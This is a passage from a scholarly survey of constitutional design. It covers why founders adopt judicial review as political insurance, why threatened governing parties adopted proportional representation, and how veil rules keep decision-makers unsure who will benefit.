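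Generality is also hard to secure. Buchanan favoured an amendment to the United States Constitution that would forbid discriminatory laws, because he believed people could agree on government that treated everyone alike. Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, replies that later politicians and judges will interpret such a clause to suit their own aims. Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states originally concerned trade, but by the 1940s the Supreme Court had let it cover almost any economic activity. Young thinks that procedural rules are more likely to produce general laws than broad principles are. A numerical voting threshold leaves less room for interpretation than a ban on discrimination, but founders may also find it easier to predict whom it will benefit. For example, a party that expects to keep 34 seats out of 100 knows that a two-thirds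 rule would give it a veto.

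## Courts and entrenched rights as insurance against losing power

A party that expects to lose an election sooner or later has a selfish reason to limit what governments may do. The usual method is to entrench a list of rights in the constitution and let judges strike down laws that violate it. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of the constitutions now in force provide for this power, known as constitutional or judicial review.

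The popularity of judicial review is a puzzle if founders pursue their own interests. Review takes power from legislators and executives, who write constitutions, and gives it to judges, who mostly do not. This is why Elster could not explain the strong courts of post-communist Eastern Europe by institutional interest. One answer, the insurance thesis, is that rulers accept courts and entrenched rights because they expect to need protection after losing power.

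### Premium and payout

The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer set out the basic idea in 1994, when he asked why some governments leave judges alone and others control them. In Ginsburg's (2002) summary of his answer, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, politicians prefer independent courts if they expect elections to continue and think they are likely to lose them. Otherwise they prefer judges they can manipulate.

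One weakness of this answer is that the next government could end the judges' independence. Ginsburg replies that the danger is smaller when the constitution protects the court, because constitutions are hard to amend. He therefore applies the argument to founders, who choose the institutions before an election they are not sure to win. The court will restrain whoever wins. For the founders, being restrained after a victory is like an insurance premium, and having their opponents restrained after a defeat is like the payout. The more likely they think they are to lose, the more they should want a strong court.

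Ginsburg expresses this as an inequality. Founders will choose judicial review if the probability of losing, multiplied by the cost of losing, is greater than the cost of having the court. A slightly fuller version separates the premium from the payout and allows for a court that fails. Let p be the probability of losing the election, L the harm that an unrestrained opponent would do, q the probability that the court can prevent it, and C the cost of being restrained while in office. A court is worth having if

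p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

The hypothetical figures below set C at 20.

| Situation | L | q | A court is worth having if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers would see their policies reversed | 60 | 100% | 25% |
| Losers would also go to prison | 180 | 100% | 10% |
| The next government might ignore the court | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| The next government would probably ignore it | 60 | 10% | 77% |

Founders do not have to dislike risk to want a court as insurance. Ginsburg says he uses the word "insurance" loosely, since even a party that cares only about its average result will want a court if it is likely enough to lose power. Courts are also cheap to run. A second chamber of parliament might protect a minority too, but it costs far more than a bench of nine or fifteen judges.

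Founders differ in what they want to protect. Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish between insurance for power, policy and persons. A party may want a fair chance of returning to office, it may want its policies to survive, or its leaders may want to stay out of prison. A constitution can provide one of these without the others. An amnesty clause, for example, protects a departing general but does not improve his party's chances at the next election.

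The method of appointing judges matters a great deal, because a party that loses power will not be choosing them. Ginsburg argues that a court appointed entirely by the president is worthless as insurance. Italy, South Korea, Mongolia and Bulgaria instead divide the appointments among three institutions. The United States and Hungary had the president nominate judges and the legislature confirm them. In Germany, each house of parliament chooses half of the constitutional court by a two-thirds majority, so the main parties informally share out the seats. Institutions that appoint judges separately can choose loyalists, but those that have to agree may leave seats empty.

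### Hirschl's rival explanation

The political scientist Ran Hirschl gave a less flattering account in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa. He argues that an established elite losing its hold on elected institutions transfers power to judges who share its values, which lets it keep getting its way without winning elections. Hirschl calls this hegemonic preservation. Economic elites who want protection for property support the transfer, as do senior judges who want more influence.

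Both theories assume that politicians fear losing power, so a strong court created by a threatened government is evidence for either. Distinguishing between them requires looking at who the politicians are, how they choose the judges and whom the judges later protect.

| Observation | If the motive is insurance | If the motive is preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the court | Any party unsure of winning, including new ones | An old elite in lasting decline |
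| How judges are chosen | By methods that rival parties trust | By methods that favour the elite's own circle |
| Whom the court protects | Whichever party is in opposition | The same groups, in or out of office |

Partlett, in *Courts and Constitution-Making*, describes Thailand's constitutional court in terms close to Hirschl's. The court sometimes stops electoral majorities from abusing constitutional rules, but it also works more generally to weaken their influence and preserve the power of a cosmopolitan elite.

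The theories partly overlap. Ginsburg accepts that founders will want a court more if they expect its judges to be loyal to them. But a fully loyal court would no longer insure all parties fairly, and the founders' rivals would have good reason to attack it once they won. The difference between the theories matters for impartiality because founders who don't know whether they will govern have to protect the opposition in general, while founders who know they will be the opposition can protect only themselves.

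### Countries that bought insurance

Ginsburg developed the thesis in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which compares constitutional courts in Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. South Korea fits the thesis best. Government and opposition politicians negotiated its constitution in 1987 and created a court to which individuals can bring complaints directly. Any of three candidates might have won the presidential election held shortly afterwards, and the winner received less than 37 percent of the vote. In 2017 and 2025, the court removed presidents whom parliament had impeached.

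In Taiwan and Mongolia a single party dominated the transition, and the courts started with less power. Taiwan's Nationalist Party already had a Council of Grand Justices, whose members it had chosen for decades, and it gradually widened access to the council as the opposition grew. In 1992 Mongolia's former communists agreed to a court whose initial rulings parliament could reject, in which case the judges had to rehear the case. Three countries are too few to establish a general pattern, but they differ in the way Ginsburg predicts.

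France expanded constitutional review as its rulers became less secure. Charles de Gaulle was confident of his popularity when he had the 1958 constitution drafted. It created a Constitutional Council that could examine laws only before they took effect and only at the request of a few senior office-holders. The Council was meant to keep parliament within its limits, not to protect citizens from the government. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, had the constitution amended so that groups of opposition legislators could refer laws to the Council. Ginsburg and Versteeg note that after the Socialists won power in 1981, the Council restrained their more radical plans. Giscard's side began to benefit within a few months of leaving office.

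Israel is a harder case. After independence in 1948 its politicians could not agree on a constitution, and opponents warned, in words Elster quotes, of "the likely calamities ensuing from a reactionary supreme court". A secular elite of mostly European origin dominated politics until the late 1970s, when power began to alternate between two large parties. In 1992 parliament passed two basic laws on civil rights, and in 1995 the Supreme Court held that it could strike down statutes that violated them. Ginsburg treats this as insurance for secular politicians who faced growing religious parties and mass immigration from the former Soviet Union, while Hirschl treats it as preservation. Hirschl's reading fits this evidence better, because the politicians Ginsburg describes were not equally likely to be on either side of the court's rulings and wanted to protect one group's values against a lasting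 change in the electorate.

In South Africa, the National Party could be almost certain of losing power. It had defended the supremacy of parliament for decades while only white voters could elect a government, but it began to support entrenched rights and a constitutional court as majority rule approached. In 1994 it won about a fifth of the vote. Hirschl reasonably sees this change as an elite protecting its property and position. The African National Congress (ANC) expected to govern but still accepted the court, because it needed an agreement with a government that controlled the army and the civil service. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, argue that such protections exist to leave each group better off inside the bargain than outside it. The National Party therefore received the insurance, while most of the burden fell on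 the ANC. The court has not served only the old elite, however. In 2021 it sent a former ANC president, Jacob Zuma, to prison for refusing to obey its order to testify before a corruption inquiry.

### Cross-national tests

A large party might also create a strong court to reassure small parties that it will not abuse its power, since they might otherwise reject the constitution. Ginsburg points out that, on this explanation, courts should be strongest where one party dominates, whereas the insurance thesis predicts that they should be weakest there, because the dominant party expects to govern and does not want to be constrained.

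He tested these predictions on 18 post-communist countries. He measured dominance by the gap between the seat shares of the two largest parties or blocs, usually in the first election after the constitution took effect. The gap was 59 percentage points in Romania and 5 in Poland. He then checked whether a wider gap went with a smaller court, shorter terms for judges and less access for citizens. He thought that more judges should reach more accurate decisions and that longer terms make judges harder to pressure.

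All three estimates ran in the direction the insurance thesis predicts. The average court had about 14 judges where the two largest parties were level, and about one judge fewer for each 10 points of the leading party's advantage. Of the three individual results, only the one for court size was statistically significant, though an index combining all three measures was also significant. The leading party's advantage was almost the same in Bulgaria (17 points) and Hungary (18 points), yet Hungary's court was open to the public and Bulgaria's was not.

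Court size is also a doubtful sign of independence. Partlett reports that Russia's 1993 constitution enlarged the constitutional court from 13 judges to 19, which let Boris Yeltsin appoint loyal new members. Belarus, where the gap was only 3 points, gave its judges 11-year terms in 1994, but Alexander Lukashenko had brought the court under his control within three years. Founders there may well have wanted insurance, but the test does not measure whether the court provided it.

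Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, used a far larger sample, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They again measured competition by the gap between the two largest parties' shares of seats. Their statistical model compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of its unchanging characteristics, and accounts for other countries' choices. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of review, but no general evidence that federalism, the spread of ideas or the spread of international norms does.

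*The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* (Kim and Nolette 2023) later contradicted part of this. Using the same measure of competition for 172 countries from 1947 to 2019, it found no significant effect on when countries set up constitutional courts. When each court was dated from the constitutional text instead of the year it began work, the effect was significant but the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts, with adoption more likely where one party had a larger lead. Legal tradition mattered much more. Countries with English-style common law were 83 percent less likely than others to establish such a court in a given year. Advice from the Venice Commission, a body of European constitutional lawyers, was associated with an almost twentyfold increase in the likelihood of adoption, although governments that seek its advice have often already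 decided to create a court.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Kim and Nolette studied only specialized constitutional courts, whereas Ginsburg and Versteeg studied judicial review in any form. A threatened party in a common-law country can insure itself by giving the power of review to the existing supreme court, which Kim and Nolette would not count. Kim and Nolette's dates are more accurate, however. The data used by Ginsburg and Versteeg list South Korea as having had a constitutional court since 1948, though the present one dates from 1988. Kim and Nolette also control for recent transitions to democracy, which made adopting a court about four times as likely. Since a transition is often when rulers first risk losing an election, this control may remove some of the effect that the insurance thesis is meant to explain.

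Both studies use the gap in seats to measure what politicians expect, but it is a rough guide. A governing party with a huge majority may know that it is about to collapse, while an ethnic majority with 52 percent of the seats may be sure of winning for generations. Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, objects that the measure also leaves out everyone except political parties. She uses the length of the constitution-making process instead and finds that longer processes produce more guarantees of judicial independence. But long negotiations may lead to more guarantees of every kind, whatever the negotiators think about their own future.

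Even a well-established link between political competition and independent courts would not prove that politicians sought insurance against losing power. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, Boston, Carlson and colleagues use a formal model to show that competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, and argue that judges gain independence as a result. In their model, this happens however likely the government is to change. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need evidence of what politicians feared when they designed the court.

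### When the insurance fails

Close competition can also make governments more eager to control judges. The political scientist Maria Popova (2012) compared candidate registration disputes and defamation lawsuits in Russia and Ukraine around the turn of the century. Under the insurance thesis, Ukraine's courts should have been more independent because its elections were closer, but she found that they were more politicized. A government that might lose next month gains a great deal from a judge who will disqualify a rival, while a secure government can leave most cases to the judges. In the inequality, competition raises both the probability of losing power and how much the government gives up by being restrained. Popova's argument applies mainly to new democracies with weak institutions, and to the daily treatment of judges more than to the design of a court.

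Courts and entrenched rights also protect those who lose power only if the next rulers obey. A court has no army and depends on officials to carry out its orders. Partlett notes that judges in Russia and Venezuela tried and failed to stop popular presidents from imposing partisan constitutions. The insurance thesis assumes that winners will obey a court they could ignore, but why they ever do is an question about constitutions in general that the thesis doesn't answer.

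A new government can instead take over the court and use it. In Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine, presidents used their influence over judges to get courts to strike down constitutions that weakened the presidency. In *The Fall of the Constitution's Political Insurance*, Sergio Verdugo (2019) describes a similar case in Bolivia. The opposition had accepted the 2009 constitution partly because it limited how long President Evo Morales could stay in office. In 2017, after voters had refused to lift the limit, the constitutional court that was supposed to enforce it ruled that Morales could run again because term limits violated his human rights.

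Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed since 1929 when, at the end of 1994, it gave the Supreme Court the power to strike down laws at the request of a third of either chamber of Congress. Jodi Finkel's *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (2005) attributes the reform to the party's fear of losing its dominance. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. The reform gave the party only partial protection, because eight of the eleven justices had to agree to annul a law.

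In 2024 another party, Morena, won the presidency by a landslide, and with its allies it gathered enough seats to amend the constitution. That September it pushed through an amendment to replace the sitting federal judges in stages with judges elected by voters. The PRI, now a small opposition party, was among those that challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court. Seven justices were willing to strike down parts of it, one fewer than the PRI's own reform required. About 13 percent of voters voted in the first judicial elections in June 2025, and most of the winning candidates for the Supreme Court had ties to the governing party.

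Hungary's Fidesz also used a two-thirds majority to reduce the powers of its constitutional court. In both countries the insurance worked until a landslide let one party amend the constitution alone, which was when the losers needed it most. Requiring a larger majority for amendments would help, but it would also make useful amendments harder. Judges can sometimes defend their own powers. When Indira Gandhi had India's parliament strip the courts of power over constitutional amendments in the 1970s, the Supreme Court relied on its doctrine that no amendment may destroy the constitution's basic structure. The doctrine remained in force after her death.

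### Rulers who are sure of staying

If p is zero, the left side of the inequality is also zero, no matter how bad defeat would be or how reliable the court is. As in the threshold model of the veil of uncertainty, risk aversion makes no difference when there is no risk. Ginsburg writes, "Autocrats have no need for judicial review." A founder who is certain to govern would be constrained by the court and never need its protection.

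Yet some autocrats have created constitutional courts. Poland's communist government provided for a constitutional tribunal in 1982, the year Garlicki's history of it, *Constitutional Court of Poland* (2021), begins. Rulers can want a court for reasons other than insurance, such as controlling lower officials or looking respectable abroad, but these reasons do not require judges who can overrule the ruler. Until the late 1990s, Poland's parliament could set aside the tribunal's rulings on statutes by a two-thirds vote. China's 1982 constitution leaves interpretation to a committee of the legislature. Ginsburg and Versteeg describe how the authorities stopped some lower courts that tried to claim the power to review administrative actions.

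An autocrat who never expects to lose an election may still fear a coup, but a court is poor protection against soldiers who have already broken the law to remove him. He is safer with a loyal guard, or with an army divided so that no general can act alone, and neither protects anyone else. Fear of losing power therefore gives rulers a reason to extend legal protection to others only if they expect their successors to obey judges.

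## Why governing parties under threat adopted proportional representation

Rulers who accept a constitutional court as insurance depend on their successors to obey it. Proportional representation protects a losing party more directly, because the party keeps seats in parliament. In the late nineteenth century every advanced country elected its parliament by plurality or majority rules, and many of the legislators who later replaced those rules owed their seats to them. Belgium adopted proportional representation in 1899 and Finland in 1906, and by 1919 Germany, Italy and all the small European states had followed, as the political scientist Carles Boix (1999) recounts in *Setting the Rules of the Game*.

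In 1970 the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan argued that proportional representation was adopted because it served both the socialist parties, which wanted seats in parliament, and the most threatened of the old parties, which wanted to keep theirs. In Belgium, Sweden and Italy, the electorate had grown from about a tenth of the male population at the end of the nineteenth century to all men after the First World War. Most of the new voters were workers, and many of them supported socialist parties.

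### Two old parties and a socialist challenger

Suppose a country has 100 single-seat districts. In every district the Liberals have 30 percent of the vote, the Conservatives 28 percent and the Socialists 42 percent. Under plurality rule the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

| Rule and strategy | Liberal seats | Conservative seats | Socialist seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, all three parties compete | 0 | 0 | 100 |
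| Plurality, the old parties each stand in half the districts | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Proportional representation | 30 | 28 | 42 |

If the old parties compete with each other, they lose every seat. Proportional representation would give them a combined 58 seats, enough to go on governing together. But an alliance would give them all 100, so parties that can form one have no need for reform. An alliance can work without every voter's cooperation. Where the Conservatives stand down, the Liberals win if just over 12 points of the Conservatives' 28 percent switch to them and the rest stay at home.

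Boix refined Rokkan's account by specifying when such cooperation fails. Voters can desert the weaker old party without any agreement between leaders if they know which party is weaker. They would know if the old parties had 40 and 18 percent of the vote, but they might not if the split were 30 and 28. Boix therefore expected governing parties to adopt proportional representation when the socialists were strong and the old parties were evenly matched. If one old party was dominant, it could expect to collect the anti-socialist vote and would keep the existing rules. If the socialists were weak, as in the United States and Canada, nobody needed to change the rules.

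Britain fits this account well. The Conservatives dominated the right after the Liberals split during the First World War, and kept plurality voting. Most Labour members of parliament favoured proportional representation until 1921, but an overwhelming majority opposed it by 1923–24, once the party had established a lead over the Liberals.

### Boix's test and its weaknesses

Boix tested the argument on 22 countries that had democratic governments between the world wars. He measured each electoral system by its effective threshold, roughly the share of the vote that gives a party an even chance of winning a seat. A lower threshold means a more proportional system. The threshold is 35 percent in single-member districts and less than 1 percent in a district with 100 seats.

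His measure of threat multiplies the socialists' share of the vote by the effective number of old parties, which is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the old parties' shares of the non-socialist vote. Two equal parties give an N of 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Multiplying the two quantities tests whether socialist strength matters more when the old parties are divided.

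Countries with higher threat scores had significantly lower thresholds, after adjustment for area, population, trade, and ethnic and religious diversity. Adding nine cases of democracy restored after 1945 hardly changed the estimate. The table gives the thresholds Boix's model predicts for an otherwise average country of about a million square kilometres.

| Effective number of old parties | Socialists at 10% | Socialists at 20% | Socialists at 30% | Socialists at 40% |
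|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 24.6 | 17.6 | 10.7 | 3.8 |

Germany, where the socialists had about 35 percent of the vote and there were six old parties, adopted a system with an electoral threshold below 2 percent. Few other countries had both a socialist vote that large and so many old parties. The averages were 22.5 percent for the socialists and about three old parties.

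Belgium is a problem for Boix's theory. The Catholic party won 51 percent of the vote in 1894, and the left had only 15 percent in Boix's data, so neither of his conditions for reform held. He replies that Belgian voters were too committed to their parties to unite against the socialists. Rokkan had made a similar argument about the distrust between Catholics and Liberals. This may be right, but Boix has no separate measure showing that commitment was stronger in Belgium than in Britain.

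In *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems* (2007), the political scientists Thomas Cusack and Torben Iversen and the economist David Soskice reanalysed Boix's data. They objected that he sometimes measured the threat at an election held after the reform. For Sweden, he used the 1921 election, when the left won 44 percent, while they preferred an earlier one, when it won only 15 percent. They dropped three countries without suitable data and changed the election year for three others. The estimated effect of threat was then about 30 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant. With only 19 countries left, that result can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

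Their other, more damaging objection is that the effective number of parties does not reliably show whether one party is dominant. Belgium's largest right-wing party led the next by 51 percent to 28 in 1894, and Australia's by only 34 to 30 in 1903, yet the two countries have nearly the same effective number (1.90 and 1.99). When Cusack and colleagues used the size of the largest party's lead instead, the effect of threat almost disappeared.

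They also point out that seven countries, including Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, had runoff elections before the reform. In the example, a second round would let Conservative voters switch to the Liberals after seeing the first results, and the Socialists would lose every seat. Boix had anticipated this argument. A runoff saves one old party by eliminating the other, and evenly matched parties cannot know which will survive, so he thought even a slightly risk-averse party would prefer proportional representation.

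"Slightly" seems too weak, because an even chance of winning all 100 seats is worth 50 seats on average, compared with about 29 under proportional representation. A party would have to care a good deal about survival to refuse that gamble. However, runoffs were less reliable than the example assumes. *The Adoption of Proportional Representation* (Leemann and Mares, 2014) reports that German right-wing parties sometimes told their supporters to abstain in the second round, which helped Social Democrats win.

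### Skills, employers and unions

Cusack and colleagues propose that the right accepted proportional representation where it wanted to cooperate with labour. They argue that a worker who spends years learning a skill useful in only one industry needs some assurance that employers will not later cut wages. An employer who buys machinery that depends on those skills needs to know that unions will not exploit this dependence. Both sides therefore want rules on training, bargaining and unemployment benefits that will survive a change of government.

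Proportional representation gives each group its own party in parliament, and strong committees then let opposition parties influence the rules. In countries such as Britain, by contrast, craft unions fought employers for control of jobs and training, so business had less to gain from cooperation. Majority voting also helped to contain the left there.

Cusack and colleagues scored 18 countries from 0 to 5 for features of economic coordination around 1900, such as guild traditions, rural cooperatives and industry-wide unions. In the 17 countries with complete data, adding this score to their model raised the explained variation in electoral thresholds from 7 to 83 percent.

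That is a striking improvement, but 14 of the 18 countries score either 0 or 5, the two extremes. Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States score 0, and the eight countries that score 5 are all in continental Europe. Anything else that separated English-speaking countries from the continent, such as British political traditions, would predict electoral systems almost as well.

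In 2010 the political scientist Marcus Kreuzer checked the statistical studies against historical research on individual countries and disputed some of the coding. Boix replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, as did Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2010). The economic account now drew on reforms within Germany, treating Saxony, Baden and Württemberg as regions with highly skilled workforces. Leemann and Mares calculated the shares of skilled workers from the 1895 census. The share was 53 percent in Saxony, but 37 percent in Baden and 36 percent in Württemberg, both about the national average.

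### How German deputies voted

National averages reveal little about what individual politicians feared, so Leemann and Mares studied a vote in the Reichstag, the German parliament, near the end of the First World War. Deputies approved a bill for proportional representation and larger districts by 55 percent to 45. The parties' positions closely matched how much the existing system had helped or hurt them at the last election.

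| Party | Share of votes, 1912 | Share of seats, 1912 | Position on the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 34.8% | 27.7% | For |
| Centre (Catholic) | 16.8% | 22.9% | Against |
| National Liberals | 13.6% | 11.3% | For |
| Free Liberals | 13.1% | 10.6% | For |
| Conservatives | 11.6% | 14.1% | Against |

The parties of the right split over reform rather than acting as one threatened bloc. The two liberal parties supported it only after their share of seats had fallen below their share of votes. Officials estimated that the Centre would lose 32 seats and the Conservatives eight, and both parties opposed the change.

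Leemann and Mares modelled the votes of 284 deputies. Their simplest model used the gap between the party's votes and seats, the Social Democratic vote in the deputy's district, and the share of skilled workers there. It classified 95 percent of the votes correctly, compared with 55 percent for guessing that everyone voted yes. Much of this success probably reflects party loyalty. The gap is the same for every deputy in a party, so the model cannot fully separate its effect from other differences between parties.

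Deputies who broke with their parties provide better evidence, because they had the same party interest as the colleagues who stayed loyal. Among Centre and Conservative deputies, those with stronger Social Democratic opponents were more likely to defect and support reform. One was Albert Thumann, a Centre deputy who had beaten a Social Democrat with 55 percent of the vote and so had a personal reason to doubt that he would win again under the old rules.

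The share of skilled workers made no clear difference, whether Leemann and Mares measured it by district, region or party. This weakens the economic explanation in a country where it should have worked well, but does not refute it for Europe as a whole. Employers and unions may have acted through national organizations, and a study of one country cannot show why Germany differed from Britain.

The Reichstag vote did not settle Germany's electoral system, because the empire collapsed in late 1918. The Social Democrats took over the government and imposed proportional representation for the election of the Weimar assembly. Cusack and colleagues cite this decision against Rokkan, since a strong left made it while the right was divided. But they also report that the Social Democrats feared the right-wing parties would unite and win a majority under the old rules. The motive was therefore still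 protection against defeat, though here the left was protecting itself from the right.

In *Parties, Legislators, and the Origins of Proportional Representation*, Cox, Fiva and Smith (2017) analyze roll calls on six Norwegian reform proposals and argue that Rokkan's theory overlooks the incentives of individual legislators because it treats each party as a single actor.

### Redrawing districts instead

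Switzerland complicates the idea that a stronger challenger makes reform more likely. *Disproportional Threat* (Emmenegger and Walter 2021) examines how Swiss members of parliament voted on proportional representation and finds that distorted seat shares influenced their votes, as in Germany. But members of established parties were less likely to support reform when the challenger had more potential support. They could protect themselves by redrawing the districts instead.

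Governing parties that could influence the district map kept majority voting even as the threat to them grew, according to Emmenegger and Walter (2023), in *Partisan districting and the adoption of proportional representation*. Suppose that the Socialists have 42 percent of the vote across ten equal districts. If their supporters live close together, the government can draw three districts containing only Socialist voters, which leaves the Socialists with about 17 percent in each of the other seven. The old parties then win 70 percent of the seats without forming an alliance, compared with 58 percent under proportional representation.

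*The Party Politics of Electoral System Choice* (Emmenegger and Walter 2026) develops this into a general theory. Governing parties first try to contain a challenger by drawing favourable districts or forming alliances. If that works, they resist reform, and the parties that lose seats as a result struggle to overcome this resistance without an outside shock. If containment is impossible, perhaps because of where the challenger's voters live, the governing parties support proportional representation to limit their losses. This helps to explain why Boix's measure performed so unevenly, since governing parties in some countries could contain a socialist vote that would have been dangerous elsewhere.

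In Switzerland as a whole, the governing Free Democrats opposed reform to the end. Conservatives and Social Democrats had to push it through against them, as Emmenegger recounts in the University of St. Gallen's *Tricks to stay in power*. Belgium's Catholics, by contrast, supported proportional representation even though they held an absolute majority.

Rulers who accept reform can still influence how proportional the new system is. Walter and Emmenegger (2019), in *Electoral reform*, find that a dominant party's self-interest could be crucial to the degree of proportionality in the Swiss cantons. One way to limit proportionality is to use small districts. If three parties have 55, 25 and 20 percent of the vote in a three-seat district, a widely used formula for allocating seats gives the largest party two seats and the smallest none.

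### Poland's communists misjudge their support

All these calculations require politicians to know roughly how they will do under each rule. Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman argued in *Strategic Fools* (2005) that parties facing extreme uncertainty can pursue their own advantage and still choose the wrong system. Poland's communist government made this mistake in 1989.

At the Round Table Talks that spring, the government and the opposition movement Solidarity agreed to hold partly free elections. The agreement reserved 65 percent of the seats in the lower house for the communists and their allies. Candidates from outside the ruling coalition could compete for the remaining 35 percent, and all 100 seats in a new Senate were open to free competition under majority voting. The government expected to win a substantial share of the Senate, but Solidarity won 99 Senate seats and every lower-house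 seat open to it.

If the communists had received a quarter of the vote in every province, proportional representation would have given them about 25 senators, while majority voting could give them none. They also had reserved seats, but two allied parties changed sides that summer, and by September a Solidarity politician, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, headed the government.

The Polish communists saw some danger, since they had protected themselves against losing the lower house. But they had governed for four decades without a competitive election, and they badly overestimated their support. The German liberals, by contrast, could compare their votes and seats at every election since 1871. The Polish communists gave up protection without realizing they needed it, unlike Havel's group in Czechoslovakia, which knowingly gave up an advantage. The communists learned from this and, as Elster notes, soon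 insisted on proportional elections.

Politicians therefore adopted power-sharing more because they foresaw a loss or had already suffered one than because they were uncertain about the future. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, a founder chooses a fair rule because he cannot tell whom it will favour. Germany's liberals chose one because they knew that the old rule favoured others, while the Centre and the Conservatives, who knew that the old rule favoured them, refused. Boix does expect rulers to prefer proportional representation when they are very unsure of the future, because it limits the worst outcome, but Poland's rulers underestimated how uncertain their future was.

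Governing parties that adopted proportional representation mainly protected themselves. In the 100-district example, it takes 58 seats from the Socialists and gives them all to the governing parties. The new rules also protected later minorities, and they lasted, partly because parties that owe their seats to proportional representation have little reason to abolish it. But the old parties protected their own seats better than they protected the money of some of their supporters. Cusack and colleagues cite research showing that countries with proportional representation have had more centre-left governments and more redistribution.

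## Rules that keep decision-makers unsure who will benefit

Germany's Centre party opposed proportional representation knowing that it would lose seats under the new system. If its deputies had been unable to tell, they would have had to judge the reform on other grounds. Veil rules, as Vermeule calls them, are legal rules that deliberately make decision-makers unsure who will gain or lose from their decisions. In a blind trust, for example, an official who regulates the stock market hands her investments to a manager who does not tell her what he buys or sells. She may still want to enrich herself, but she cannot tell which decisions would do so.

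Buchanan and Tullock were concerned with the people who write a constitution, whereas Vermeule is mainly concerned with the legislators, presidents and judges who work under one. He also has a more modest aim than Rawls or Harsanyi, who disagreed about what an impartial person would choose. Veil rules target crude abuses that any account of impartiality condemns, such as legislators raising their own pay or punishing their enemies for acts that were legal at the time, so drafters can write them without settling that dispute.

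### Other ways to restrain self-interest

Conflict-of-interest rules, by contrast, make decision-makers sure that they will not gain from a decision, by barring them from either the benefit or the decision. For example, the United States Constitution bars sitting members of Congress from serving as judges, so a legislator who votes to raise judges' salaries knows that he will not receive one while he stays in Congress.

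Recusal removes the decision-maker who stands to benefit, rather than the benefit itself. A judge with money at stake in a case must step aside. When the Senate tries an impeached president, the Chief Justice presides instead of the vice president, who would become president after a conviction. The Constitution could have let the vice president preside and then barred him from succeeding, but Vermeule points out that the presidency would then have gone to the country's third choice at best, for little benefit.

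The separation of powers limits what self-interest can achieve without altering it. It divides decisions among institutions with conflicting interests, so that each can block the others. Madison preferred this method, and in *Federalist No. 10* he dismissed as "impracticable" the idea of giving all citizens the same passions and interests. The three methods would treat a vote by legislators on their own pay as follows.

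| Method | Effect on a legislator who votes for a pay rise |
|---|---|
| Veil rule | The rise starts after the next election, which he may lose |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | He never receives a rise that he voted for |
| Separation of powers | He would receive the rise, but the president can veto it |

### Robespierre's self-denying ordinance

The best-known conflict-of-interest rule for constitution-makers is the French self-denying ordinance. On 16 May 1791 Robespierre moved that no member of the assembly then writing the constitution could sit in the first legislature elected under it. He and his supporters feared that drafters who expected seats in the new legislature would give it too much power. The deputies adopted the motion unanimously. One deputy's biographer described some of them as "drunk with disinterestedness", but Elster suspects that many were afraid of not seeming disinterested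 enough.

Benjamin Franklin had tried something similar at Philadelphia when he moved that senators should receive no salary. He expected some of the younger delegates to become senators, and he wanted nobody to be able to accuse the Convention of having "carved out places for ourselves". His motion failed by six votes to five.

The French ordinance came too late to influence the most important decisions about the legislature. In September 1789, the assembly had chosen a single chamber and given the king only the power to delay its laws. The deputies could then still expect to sit in the chamber they were designing.

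The ordinance also deprived the new legislature of experience. When it met in October 1791, many of its 745 members had served in local government, but none had sat in the assembly that wrote the constitution. Robespierre and other former deputies kept their influence through the political clubs of Paris. The legislature declared war on Austria in April 1792, and in August an uprising in Paris brought down the monarchy and the constitution. Inexperience was at most part of the cause, because few people trusted the king after he tried to flee the country in June 1791.

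A veil rule would have left the deputies unsure whether they would have a seat in the new legislature. Vermeule says the most obvious version would have filled it at random. This would have let some experienced members return, though nobody could have known in advance which ones.

### Prospective and general laws

Vermeule describes four tactics that veil rules use: requiring laws to apply only to future conduct (prospectivity), requiring them to apply to everyone (generality), making decisions last (durability), and postponing their effect (delay).

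The Constitution's ex post facto clauses are an example of prospectivity. They forbid Congress and the states to punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time, or to increase the punishment afterwards. Legislators who write a retroactive law can find out who did what and target their enemies. Predicting who will commit an offence is much harder, and people who know the law can avoid breaking it.

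Setting rules in advance is also useful outside criminal law. The Constitution lets Congress decide who becomes president if both the president and the vice president die. If Congress waited until that happened, its members would know the possible successors and could manoeuvre to install their favourite. In 1886 the Senate considered a bill on counting disputed presidential votes. Senator John Sherman noted that it came at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Congress passed the law the following year. But setting rules in advance cannot prevent later disputes over what they mean. In January 2021 allies of Donald Trump argued that the vice president could set aside some of the votes, and Congress clarified the law in 2022.

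The ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial, is meant to keep laws general. If a law has to apply to everyone, legislators run some risk that they or their friends will break it. Vermeule uses three imaginary statutes, each imposing the death penalty for theft, to show why a constitution needs both generality and prospectivity.

| Who is put to death | Prospective | General |
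|---|---|---|
| Anyone who steals from now on | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone who has already stolen | No | Yes |
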